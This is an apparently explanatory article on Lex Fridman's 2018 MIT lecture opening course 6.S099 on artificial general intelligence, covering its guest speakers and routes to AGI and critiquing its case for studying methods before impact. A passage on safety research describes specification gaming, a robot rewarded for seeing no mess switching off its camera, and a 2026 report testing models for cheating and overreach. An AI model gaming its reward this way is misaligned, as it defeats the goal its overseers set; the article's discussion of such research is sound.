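# Lex Fridman's opening lecture of MIT 6.S099: Artificial General Intelligence (2018)

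## What was the lecture, and what course did it open?

On Monday 22 January 2018, Lex Fridman, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a 51-minute lecture called "Artificial General Intelligence". It opened MIT course 6.S099, a short public course of the same name. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, and Fridman uses the term interchangeably with "human-level intelligence". He thinks questions about AGI should start from how engineers build such systems and where current methods fail. Most of the lecture previews the course, with about half of it spent on the guest speakers and their work and another five minutes on the student projects.

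Whisper, a speech-recognition program, produced the transcript of the lecture, *MIT AGI*, and nobody seems to have corrected it, so it needs to be read with some care. It renders "Pareto front" as "parade of front" and Ilya Sutskever as "Ilyas Eskiver", and it describes a computation that runs in parallel on a graphics chip as "paralyzed". It also doesn't mark changes of speaker. Around the 27th minute, several lines about robots and jealousy appear to come from a video clip of Sophia, a talking humanoid robot, rather than from Fridman.

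### Fridman in January 2018, and MIT's January term

Fridman came to the subject through research on driving. He earned all his degrees at Drexel University in Philadelphia, and his 2014 doctorate was on identifying people from their behaviour, such as how they handle a phone or a keypad. He then spent six months at Google working on the same problem before moving to MIT, according to Drexel University's *Alum Lex Fridman Visits From MIT To Lead Public "AI" Lecture*. At MIT he joined the AgeLab, whose research includes how drivers cope with automated vehicles. He was a member of the research staff, not a professor.

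By June 2017 he was leading seven computer engineers there, according to MIT News' *AgeLab researching autonomous vehicle systems in ongoing collaboration with Toyota*. The team had set up a camera at a busy campus intersection and used software to analyse how more than 100,000 pedestrians moved as they decided whether to cross. Fridman also studied drivers' faces, head positions, drowsiness and attention. Both interests recur in the student projects of 6.S099. One project puts unpredictable pedestrians in front of a simulated car, and another has a computer-generated face express emotions.

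Fridman also taught 6.S094, a course on deep learning for self-driving cars, and had lectured on that subject in 2017. He ran the two courses side by side in January 2018, according to *Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, a JetsonHacks blog post from those weeks.

Teaching two courses in one month is less unusual in January, which MIT sets aside for its Independent Activities Period instead of ordinary teaching. In 2018 this four-week term ran from 8 January to 2 February, according to MIT's *About IAP*. Students, faculty, staff and alumni can all organise activities, as MIT's *IAP* explains, so a research scientist could offer a course without being a professor. Offerings have ranged from subjects for credit to a "Battle of the Brownies", which MIT News mentions from an earlier year.

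### What the course asked of people

Tencent Cloud's *2018MIT课程* (2018) includes a copy of the course page from about 10 January 2018. The course's stated aim is "an engineering approach to exploring possible research paths toward building human-level intelligence". The page lists deep learning, robotics, psychology and several other fields the course will draw on, with AI safety and ethics as additional topics. One of the listed fields is computational neuroscience, the study of the brain as a computing system, but Fridman admits in the lecture's closing minutes that, "shockingly", the first two weeks have no speaker on it.

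Most sessions were at seven in the evening in the same lecture room, and "Listeners are welcome", the page says. Registered MIT students had more to do. They had to create an account on the course website, submit five links to VoteAI and vote on ten. VoteAI was a site where users voted articles, papers and videos about AGI up or down and marked whether each was positive or negative in sentiment. Students also had to enter one of three competitions:

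- DreamVision, for dreamlike video made with neural networks
- Angel, for a synthetic face that expresses emotion
- EthicalCar, for a simulated car that shares the road with pedestrians

### The guest speakers

Fridman names nine guests in the lecture. The table compares his line-up with the early schedule and MIT's *Lectures on Deep Learning, Robotics, and AI*, a later list of recorded talks.

| Speaker | Affiliation | Field | Date in early schedule | In MIT's list of recordings |
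|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Tenenbaum | MIT | Computational cognitive science | 23 January | Yes |
| Ray Kurzweil | Google | Future of intelligence | 24 January | Yes |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett | Northeastern University | Psychology of emotion | 25 January | Yes |
| Nate Derbinsky | Northeastern University | Cognitive modelling | 26 January | Yes |
| Andrej Karpathy | Tesla | Deep learning | 29 January | No |
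| Stephen Wolfram | Wolfram Research | Knowledge-based programming | Absent | Yes |
| Richard Moyes | Article 36, a UK non-profit | Autonomous weapons policy | Absent | Yes |
| Marc Raibert | Boston Dynamics | Robotics | 31 January | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Deep reinforcement learning | 1 February | Yes |

The programme clearly changed in the twelve days or so before the opening night. Wolfram and Moyes are not on the early schedule, but Fridman announced Wolfram for the following Monday evening and Moyes for the Tuesday. Fridman himself had apparently been due to give a lecture that Tuesday called "Turing Test and Beyond" (the schedule has "Tue, Jan 20", which must be a misprint for the 30th). The Turing test is Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. On 22 January Fridman postponed the topic to March, when he said there would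 be a project and a speaker on language processing.

It is less clear whether Karpathy spoke. The first schedule gave him an early-afternoon slot on 29 January, and Fridman still counted him among the guests a week before that date, but MIT's list of recordings does not include him. The list is labelled a selection, so his absence is not evidence that the talk never took place. He may have spoken without being recorded, or the recording may have stayed private.

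### The 51 minutes in order

The times below follow *MIT AGI*, rounded to the nearest half minute.

- **0:00 to 6:00.** Fridman gives the mission of the course, "to engineer intelligence". He sets it against black-box reasoning, his term for reasoning about AGI's effects on society without looking at how it would work. Confusingly, he also speaks of "the black box of AGI", by which he means the unknown methods inside such a system, and these are exactly what he wants the course to study.
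- **6:00 to 11:00.** He mocks press hype about AI, then warns engineers against thinking that consequences are somebody else's business. He compares the search for AGI to feeling for a light switch in a dark room of unknown size.
- **11:00 to 15:00.** He talks about exploration as a motive for the whole field.
- **15:00 to 21:30.** Course business: the website, the requirements, the three competitions and VoteAI.
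- **21:30 to 46:30.** The guest speakers, one by one, with a good deal of teaching folded in.
- **46:30 to 48:30.** He asks how much of an intelligent system, from its sensors to its actions, a machine could learn for itself.
- **48:30 to the end.** He lists topics for later in 2018, among them bias, creativity and brain simulation, and thanks the audience.

Fridman comes closest to saying why anyone should want to build AGI in a passage on exploration that has little to do with the technical content. He mentions an ancient voyage towards the Arctic, which he dates to 325 BCE, then Columbus, Darwin on the Beagle and Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961. He reads from a short book on exploration by the historian Stewart Weaver, who calls travel for the sake of discovery "a human compulsion". Fridman says the same desire drives him and many others in AI, underneath the talk of jobs, cures and money.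 His only evidence for this is his own case and his impression of colleagues.

Fridman spends more than ten minutes, about a fifth of the lecture, introducing Karpathy, because he uses that introduction to explain deep learning in general. He spends about twenty seconds on Derbinsky. He explains the emphasis by saying that much of the course connects to deep learning because many of the recent breakthroughs came from there.

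### The terms, and the AI that the audience knew

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are the network's parameters. To train a network, engineers have to express their goal for the system formally as a loss function, a number that training is meant to reduce. For a program that sorts photographs, the loss function might measure how far the program's answers are from the right ones. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Fridman equates it with representation learning, in which a network learns to re-describe raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, so that a task on the data becomes easy.

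Machine learning methods differ in how much help people give the machine. In supervised learning, people label the examples beforehand, such as by marking which photographs show cats and which show dogs. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without such labels. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error from rewards, as when a program plays a game repeatedly and receives only the result as feedback.

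Two more terms come up in the second half of the lecture. End-to-end learning means learning the whole path from raw sensor data to action, with no hand-built stages in between. The Pareto front, used in discussing EthicalCar, is the set of options where a designer can improve one goal only by giving up some of another. For EthicalCar, those goals are the car's speed and the safety of pedestrians.

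In January 2018 the best results in AI were impressive but narrow. Neural networks classified images better than people did on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used as a test. Fridman introduces Karpathy, who had taken the test himself, as its "state of the art human", at about 95% accuracy. A few months earlier DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and beat the previous version of AlphaGo. Fridman's example of a large network, the image classifier ResNet-152, had 60 million connections, compared with the thousand trillion he gives for the human brain. Results in conversation were less impressive. Fridman tells the audience that Sophia, a robot that had charmed the press, is "an art exhibit" with trivial technology underneath. OpenAI did not publish the first GPT model,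 the ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, until June 2018.

### From course to podcast

Fridman also put talks from the course on YouTube for free. JetsonHacks was already pointing readers to the playlist while the course was running. The evening sessions spanned two weeks, but some of the talks took much longer to appear online. Wolfram's went up on 2 March 2018, according to the web archive Ghostarchive (2018), and Sutskever's on 25 April, according to its video page, *Ilya Sutskever* (2018).

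In the opening lecture, Fridman says that Barrett has asked for a conversation with him instead of giving a talk, which he expects to be "a little bit challenging and fun". He also says the course will continue after the first two weeks, with more speakers and with conversations on video. One of those conversations, with Max Tegmark, became the first episode of his podcast. Tegmark is an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The episode's page describes it as part of the MIT course on AGI. In the recording, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, Fridman gives the course number in his first sentence and sends viewers to the course website. The video probably went online no later than 25 April, because it appears just below Sutskever's talk in the newest-first listing of Summify's *Lex Fridman*.

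Fridman continued to use the two labels together for the rest of the year. In December 2018 he released an interview with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018) announced on December 9. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, Fridman introduces the interview as part of both the MIT course and "the artificial intelligence podcast", which was the podcast's original name until it was renamed after him in 2020.

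The podcast later reached far more people than the lecture. An October 2025 copy of Let's Play Index's *MIT AGI*, a log of YouTube statistics, lists 139,650 views for the lecture, on a channel with 4.82 million subscribers.

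## Why does the lecture put building before prediction, and does the argument hold?

Fridman uses the opening minutes to defend the design of his course. He wants it to balance black-box reasoning, an "over-represented" view in which people go straight to asking whether robots will kill everyone or free everyone from work. He finds these questions interesting, but he doesn't want the course to start there. His argument runs through several passages of *MIT AGI*, and in order it goes roughly like this:

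1. Public discussion gives too much room to the effects of AGI and too little to its methods.
2. People disagree about the effects mainly because they disagree about how hard AGI is to build.
3. Nobody knows how hard it is, and the way to get a feel for it is to study current methods and find where they fail.
4. So it is "not constructive" to discuss impact, safety and ethics without also studying the methods.

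Fridman supports the first step only with examples of hype in the press. These don't show that the researchers who worried about AGI in 2018 were ignoring its methods.

The second step has a bigger problem. How hard AGI is to build mostly determines when it arrives. It also affects the consequences somewhat, because a slow route gives society more time to adjust, but much of the disagreement would remain. Two people can agree that AGI is thirty years away and still disagree about whether it will do what its owners want, or about who should own it.

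In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, more or less reverses Fridman's order. He thinks people can sometimes say useful things about what a big development would lead to, whenever it comes, but can rarely predict its timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

### Fridman's own doubts, and the dark room

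Fridman believes that AGI is "very far away", but adds that it may not be far away in time, because a few breakthroughs, or even one, could change everything. He also says, without giving figures, that new technologies have spread faster in every decade of the past century, so a new idea could have widespread effects "overnight". He admits that engineers tend to be cynical about AGI because every part of the work is so difficult, but he warns them not to trust their cynicism too much.

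Fridman also holds engineers responsible for the consequences of their work. He brings up the scientists who built nuclear weapons around the Second World War, and calls "I'm just a scientist" a flawed way of thinking. He says engineers have to consider the big picture and prevent the near-term harms that good engineering can prevent.

Fridman compares the search for artificial general intelligence to looking for a light switch in a dark room, where nobody knows where the switch is. Some people insist that the room is small and that we will find the switch at any moment. Fridman thinks we know very little and have to stumble around to find out how far away we are. He uses "singularity" to mean the moment when the intelligence of our own systems truly surprises us. Other writers usually use the word for something larger, runaway growth in technology.

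The image causes more trouble for his argument than he seems to notice, because how much you learn by stumbling around depends on the room. Suppose the switch could be in any of 20 places, all equally likely, and you try them one at a time. At the start you can expect to need 10.5 tries. After ten failures you can expect to need only 5.5 more, so you can tell that you are getting closer. But a reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay compared the uncertainty to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. In that case, the expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 appears.

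Fridman's dark room lies somewhere between these cases. Nobody knows its size, and a long run of failures might only mean that the room is large. The room also stays dark until someone flips the switch, so anyone who plans to prepare once AGI looks close might get no warning.

### Do the methods have to come first?

Fridman doesn't make entirely clear how much he is asking for. He may only want people who work on safety and ethics to know the methods, or he may hold the stronger view that society should find out how hard AGI is before turning to its impact.

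The lecture supports both. About three and a half minutes in, Fridman says that discussing safety and ethics isn't constructive "without also deeply considering" the methods. Two minutes later he says we need to explore how far away AGI is "before we consider" its future impact on society. By the eighth minute he is saying "We have to do both".

The weak reading fits the rest of the lecture better. Fridman calls questions of safety and ethics "extremely important" and has invited Ray Kurzweil to talk about the future and Richard Moyes to talk about autonomous weapons. He also asks how engineers can design systems today that would lead to safe ones tomorrow. He mainly seems to want "a lot more emphasis" on building, and "before we consider" may just be loose speech.

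The weak claim is hard to disagree with, and some safety researchers were already following it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, examines how the machine learning of its day could go wrong by accident. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. The paper also proposes experiments that researchers could run on such problems with existing systems.

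Several of these authors built learning systems themselves. Fridman's division between futurists and engineers leaves out this group, which best meets his own standard.

### What happens if everyone waits

Yudkowsky wrote against people who thought AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on its safety. Fridman doesn't say that, but anyone who takes "before we consider" literally would also delay that work until they had a better idea of how far away AGI is.

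Yudkowsky repeats an analogy from Stuart Russell, whom Fridman interviewed later in 2018, for what is wrong with this. If astronomers picked up radio signals and spotted a spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who still wanted to wait should have a schedule of what has to happen and how long before the landing, and that without one they are probably putting it off.

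The spaceship analogy favors Russell's side because it assumes astronomers know that the ship is coming and when, while nobody in 2018 knew whether or when AGI would arrive. It does show that a distance of thirty years doesn't by itself justify waiting.

Suppose AGI arrives in year 30, good safeguards take ten years to develop, and clear warning comes in year 27. People who start in year 20 finish just in time, but those who wait for the warning finish in year 37, seven years late. Waiting is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to finish the work, which in this example means at least ten years.

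Yudkowsky doubts that there will be a clear warning before AGI arrives. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky picked cases where the experts were too pessimistic, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. His argument requires only that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

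Yudkowsky also cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it, and nobody looks foolish for getting up. Yudkowsky thinks AGI will have no such alarm, because people will always be able to dispute the signs of danger.

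This also raises a problem for the third step of Fridman's argument, in which he expects engineers who work on the methods to develop a sense of how far away AGI is. Yudkowsky argues that people at the front of the field will always find the work hard, even as their tools improve, because nobody pays them to do what is already easy. He asked on Twitter how many years back you would have to go for one computer science graduate to do in a week anything the whole research community could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

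At one conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, where the best result had been 50 to 60%. A few months later researchers had reached about 70%, so the prediction still held, but by a smaller margin.

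Yudkowsky's other evidence is a 2017 survey of machine learning researchers by Grace and colleagues. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky concludes that the researchers were not really estimating anything. One reader objected that the second group had first answered questions about increasingly difficult jobs, which could have led them to give a later date. Either way, the answers of people who worked with the methods every day differed by decades depending on how the question was asked.

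The one good argument left for waiting is that early work may aim at the wrong kind of system. Much of AI in the 1980s consisted of hand-written rules, and safeguards for checking those rules would have done little for a neural network with millions of learned parameters.

In the example above, suppose four of the ten years of work would still be useful for the system that finally arrives. Starting early would then leave six years of work when the warning comes, so the safeguards would be three years late instead of seven. Starting early wouldn't help if none of the early work applied to that system.

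So a lot depends on how much carries over. In at least one encouraging case, a problem did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming is what the cleaning robot does when it switches off its camera. *Concrete Problems* predates the first GPT model, yet it describes this problem, which Google's engineers still test for a decade later. The solutions may not carry over, even though the problem did.

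The risk that safety work will target the wrong system is a good reason to keep it close to current methods, as Fridman wants, but a poor reason to delay it.

### The for loop and the "baby AI"

Fridman's first example of hype is a meme he found on Twitter. On the left, a Google intern types a for loop, a few lines of code that repeat an instruction, to run a grid search on a neural network. A grid search tries every combination of some settings. With four learning speeds and three network sizes, for example, it would train twelve networks and keep the best one. The right side shows how the media would report the same event, with Google's AI creating its own "baby AI".

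The target was very likely AutoML, which Le and Zoph introduced on Google's research blog in May 2017 in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*. They wanted to automate the design of neural networks, because even a typical ten-layer network has about ten billion possible designs. A controller network proposes a design, the software trains and tests a network of that design, and the controller uses the result to improve its next proposal. After thousands of rounds, the designs matched those of human experts on two small, standard tests. The family language started at Google, where Le and Zoph called each proposed design a "child".

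In November, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) moved on to the much larger ImageNet collection in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*. Applying the method directly would have taken many months, so they had it design only two types of layer on a small data set, then stacked copies of those layers into a full network called NASNet. NASNet reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.2% better than any published result and level with the best unpublished one.

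Journalists then left out most of the human contribution. The Independent reported that Google's AI had created its own "child", and that this could trigger fears about what else AI might create without people. Tech Monitor's *Google AI creates novel neural network NASNet* opened with *Blade Runner* and an AI "capable of reproduction". ScienceAlert wrote that the child "outperformed all of its human-made counterparts", which is more than Google had claimed. Skycak, in *Cutting Through the Hype of AI*, quotes a real headline that is more extreme than the meme: "Google Supercomputer Gives Birth To Its Own AI Child".

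The meme is also a bit unfair to Google, because AutoML's controller learns from one trial to the next and a grid search doesn't. But later evidence partly supports the meme. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that trying designs at random, and stopping the poor ones early, did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard tests.

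By autumn 2026 the headline was much harder to dismiss. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic based that figure on ratings from its own models, so an outside check would be useful.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research.

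Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure what to make of it. Those researchers were still arguing about what it meant, even though they had about as good a view of the methods as anyone could have.

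Google DeepMind seemed to give two different answers within two months on whether AI was speeding up its research. In October Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, though some parts of the work were automated, with people still involved. On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

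Part of the gap may come from different definitions of recursive self-improvement. The newspaper uses the term for AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves it for a system that could develop its own successor with no human help, and adds, "We are not there yet."

Fridman's advice to ask what the system actually did is as useful for these reports as it was for NASNet. Asking this made the 2017 news look less significant, but in 2026 it shows a real change in who does the research. An engineer who had learned from the meme to dismiss such headlines would have missed that change.

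### Sophia

Fridman calls Sophia, the talking robot, "an art exhibit" and says it shows how easily a face and a little wit can trick people into seeing intelligence. By January 2018, Sophia had many admirers, Saudi Arabia had made it a citizen, and journalists often reported its threats to destroy all humans.

Other researchers were ruder. On 4 January, less than three weeks before the lecture, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, wrote on Twitter that Sophia was to AI as conjuring is to real magic. He suggested the name "Wizard-of-Oz AI" and accused the news site that had interviewed the robot of being "complicit in this scam". In a later Facebook post, quoted by The Daily Dot, he called Sophia a puppet with "zero understanding of what it says".

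Ben Goertzel, the chief scientist behind Sophia, defended it in Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*. He said he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. He explained that it ran a "sophisticated chatbot" for journalists, a script for a speech at the United Nations, and sometimes his own AI software, OpenCog. He said nothing at Facebook or Google was general intelligence either, and he objected to LeCun treating one kind of narrow AI as real and another as fake. He also thought most people wanted to relate to Sophia as a character and didn't care whether it understood them.

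Goertzel and LeCun agree that Sophia was not AGI, but they disagree about whether its makers misled people. Goertzel had been fairly open about the robot's limits. In a Business Insider article that the World Economic Forum (2017) republished, a journalist asked Sophia how it learned things. The robot replied with a question about the Bitcoin bubble, and Goertzel agreed that it didn't seem to know. But David Hanson, whose company built Sophia, had described it as "basically alive", and Goertzel's defence doesn't cover that claim.

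Sophia is a good example for the weak version of Fridman's argument. Without knowing how the robot worked, nobody could tell from a charming answer on stage whether a program had produced it or a person had written it beforehand. Sophia doesn't support the strong version, because a robot built with trivial technology provides very little evidence about how far away AGI is.

Fridman debunks, but he also calls Sophia "beautiful", and he wants to use Angel, one of his own student projects, to find out whether a much simpler face can make people feel something.

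### Exploration as a reason to build

All this concerns how to study AGI. Fridman attributes the desire to create it to the human drive to explore. That may well be what motivates him and his colleagues, but explaining why people build something doesn't show that they should. Even the passage he reads from Stewart Weaver's book allows for "worthy and unworthy motives".

Fridman's examples differ in who bore the risk. Yuri Gagarin mostly risked his own life. Columbus's voyage, which Fridman calls flawed, opened the way to the colonisation of the Americas, and the people who suffered most from that had no say in it. AGI looks more like Columbus's voyage, since its effects would reach far beyond the people who chose to build it.

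Weaver also writes that the urge to explore "will never rest at any frontier". If that is true of AI researchers, some will keep trying to build AGI whatever others think, which gives people who worry about the result more reason to start preparing early.

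## Which routes to general intelligence does it survey, and how have they fared?

Fridman spends more time on deep learning than on any other route to AGI. He explains it with a blue curve and a red curve that no straight line can separate.

Circles give a simple version of the problem. Suppose blue points lie on a circle of radius 1 and red points on a circle of radius 2, both centred at the origin. The blue point (1, 0) lies between the red points (−2, 0) and (2, 0), so no straight line can have both red points on one side and that blue point on the other. But if you describe each point by x² + y², every blue point becomes 1 and every red point becomes 4, and a threshold of 2.5 separates them.

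Here a person chose the feature x² + y², but in deep learning the network has to find useful features itself, which Fridman calls representation learning. Nobody could write a formula that recognizes cats from the pixels of a photograph, but each layer of a network can transform the previous layer's output until a rule as simple as the threshold is enough. Networks learn these transformations through backpropagation, which works backwards from the output error to calculate how to change each parameter.

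In his talk in the same course, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, Sutskever tried to explain why this works. The best predictor would be the shortest program that reproduces the data, because it would have captured every regularity in them. Nobody knows how to search for that program, since changing one line can change everything a program does. But backpropagation can find a good network by making many small changes to its parameters, and a deep network is worth finding because it can do a lot of computing. Sutskever compares one with 50 layers to a parallel computer that runs for 50 steps.

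### The comparison with the brain

Fridman says the brain has 100 billion neurons and 1,000 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. He compares the synapses with the 60 million parameters of ResNet-152, a ratio of about 17 million to one.

His brain figures are on the high side. Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in 2009. Estimates of synapses vary much more, usually from about 100 trillion up to Fridman's 1,000 trillion.

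The bigger mistake is using ResNet-152 for the comparison, because it was far from the largest network of its day. A year before the lecture, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google had built networks with up to 137 billion parameters, described in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). These networks used a "mixture of experts", in which a small network picks a few of many sub-networks to handle each input, so most of the parameters are idle for any given input. Using the 137 billion figure lowers Fridman's ratio from 17 million to about 7,300.

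Neither ratio means very much, because a parameter is one stored number, while a synapse is a living junction that can change within milliseconds and where the timing of signals matters. ResNet-152 also reuses the same parameters across a picture, while the brain needs separate synapses for different parts of the visual field. The network's designers counted 11.3 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, so it uses each parameter nearly 190 times on average. In late 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that human neurons may also do more computing than people think.

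Fridman has better support for saying that the brain uses less power, never stops learning, and learns by a method that is mostly unknown. His speakers disagreed about how much that method matters. In *Future of Intelligence*, Kurzweil said the brain doesn't use backpropagation, though his team at Google used it in a model inspired by the brain. Sutskever expected backpropagation to stay "till the very end", and thought people would build human-level systems before they understood how the brain works.

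### Memorisation, reasoning and understanding

Fridman likens supervised learning to memorisation, reinforcement learning to reasoning, and unsupervised learning to understanding. The comparison is a handy way to remember how much help people give the machine, but it describes poorly what the machine does.

Researchers tested image classifiers on new photographs, where a network that had only memorised its labelled ones would fail. Still, Tenenbaum's *MIT AGI* talk the next day shows what Fridman may have had in mind. Captioning programs had beaten people on test photographs from the same collection as their training photographs. When a Twitter bot ran one of these programs on random pictures from the web, the program produced captions such as "a necklace made of bananas", and described a group of people on an empty mountain. The training photographs had a lot of people in them. Tenenbaum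 admitted to choosing some of the funnier examples.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require reasoning either, since blind trial and error can be enough. The label fits better now than it did in 2018, because companies use reinforcement learning to train language models that work through a problem in many steps before answering.

Unsupervised learning is closest to how language models get most of their knowledge, by predicting the next piece of unlabelled text. But they can also recite passages from that text, so learning without labels can still involve memorisation.

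### The other routes

Tenenbaum thought that deep learning had nearly solved pattern recognition, but that intelligence is mostly about modelling the world. He proposed that people have something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. In one experiment, people looked at red and yellow blocks on a table and judged which colour was more likely to fall off if someone bumped the table. His group's model ran a few rough simulations of the bump and averaged the results. The blocks' exact paths varied between simulations, but usually the same colour fell. The model's answers were close to people's, although nobody had trained it on the task.

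The group used a similar method to guess what someone is reaching for. Their model plans the most efficient reach to each of 16 objects and compares these plans with the movement so far. If two objects start out equally likely and the movement fits one plan three times better, that object gets a 75% chance. The model usually identified the right object well before the hand reached it.

Tenenbaum doubted that scaling up deep learning was the best way to get such abilities, though he didn't rule it out. He cited a photograph Karpathy had once written about, in which Barack Obama secretly presses his foot on the scale while another man weighs himself. Karpathy had told him by email that machines had made little progress towards understanding it in five years. Five years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed a language model explaining the joke in a picture of a phone with an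 old monitor plug attached. The model had no built-in physics engine, so deep learning went further on this kind of test than Tenenbaum expected. His other complaint, that machines need far too many examples, has held up much better.

Derbinsky wanted to fit the separate parts of a mind together. Psychologists can predict how long people take to point at a target, or how much practice speeds them up, but nobody can combine these laws into a system that can play chess. A cognitive architecture provides the memories, learning methods and way of choosing actions that a system uses for every task. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) calls it "task-independent infrastructure".

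In Soar, rules propose actions, a decision procedure picks one, and the cycle has to take less than 50 milliseconds. Derbinsky's *MIT AGI* talk includes a film of Rosie, a robot arm that uses Soar. Its teacher explains that blue is a colour and guides it through moving a blue block to the table. Rosie can then move a green block to the garbage without more help.

The leading AI systems didn't grow out of Soar, but some of its structure has reappeared in systems built around language models. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Theodore Sumers and colleagues, describes AI agents in Derbinsky's terms, with a language model surrounded by memories, possible actions and a decision cycle.

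Wolfram, in *Computational Universe*, argued that a useful system doesn't have to resemble a brain. He had once thought it did, but got nothing interesting out of neural networks in 1980. His question-answering system, Wolfram Alpha, has about 15 million lines of code and terabytes of data. It locates the International Space Station by using radar tracking data and solving the equations of motion. It was less reliable at interpreting English. When Wolfram asked for the number of MIT students divided by the population of Cambridge, it divided by the number of students at Cambridge University instead.

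Fridman hoped that machines could build such stores of knowledge from what neural networks learn, and then reason with them. Instead, language models picked up many facts in training, and engineers gave them systems like Wolfram's as tools. From March 2023, ChatGPT could send questions to Wolfram Alpha.

Fridman also mentions Wolfram's cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Under one such rule, a cell is on if exactly one of its two neighbours in the previous row was on. If the first row has a single cell on, the first four rows are 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101, and later rows form triangles inside triangles. Fridman likes cellular automata, as he likes neural networks, because simple units produce complex results. That is more of an analogy than a method, and none of the leading AI systems came from it.

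In *Boston Dynamics*, Raibert started with the robot's body. He wanted low-level control that could handle shoves and slips, so that the robot's planner wouldn't have to deal with every detail of the world. His engineers wrote many separate controllers, each for a small range of situations, and constantly broke and repaired the robots. In delivery tests at employees' homes, a robot managed 70 to 80% of the stairs and entrances.

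These machines did little human-like thinking, as Raibert himself had told Tenenbaum's research centre. He later took up robot intelligence as well. Boston University's *Making the Future Happen with Marc Raibert* reports a talk in which he described his aim of making robots smarter "in body and mind".

Kurzweil mainly gave a reason to expect every method to improve. He cited a government study of 23 engineering problems in which better hardware had brought a gain of about a thousandfold over a decade, and better software a gain of about 26,000-fold. He was right that growth in computing would matter enormously. He also thought deep learning lacked a hierarchy of modules like the brain's, but language models have improved greatly without his design.

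### Can a machine learn the whole path?

Near the end, Fridman arranges these abilities in a stack. Cameras and other sensors take in raw data, and the system extracts features, works out what is there, combines that into knowledge, reasons about it and acts. In 2018 deep learning could learn the lower part, from pixels to a label. He asks whether a machine could learn the whole stack end to end, from raw data to action, "in the same way that humans do".

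Humans may not be a good example of this. Tenenbaum thinks babies start life with something like his game engine, and Sutskever told Patel that evolution probably helped people a lot with vision and movement. If so, much of the human stack is in place before a child learns anything.

For work on a computer, the answer to Fridman's question is now largely yes. A single network can learn all the steps, from reading text or a picture to reasoning about it and issuing commands, though people still choose the training data and the rewards.

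Physical action has been harder. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written code in its city-driving software with one network trained on video, but the driver still had to supervise it. Sutskever said in the 2025 interview that simulation could make robots dexterous, but that it seemed "very out of reach" to teach a robot a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person learns one.

### The route that was missing

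Fridman puts off language processing until March, and he doesn't mention the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers at Google had published it in June 2017. A transformer processes all the words of a passage in parallel and learns how much each word should draw on the others. Fridman's example of a new idea that might "change everything" is Geoffrey Hinton's capsule networks, which group neurons to keep track of the position and orientation of an object's parts. Capsule networks have had little influence on large models since.

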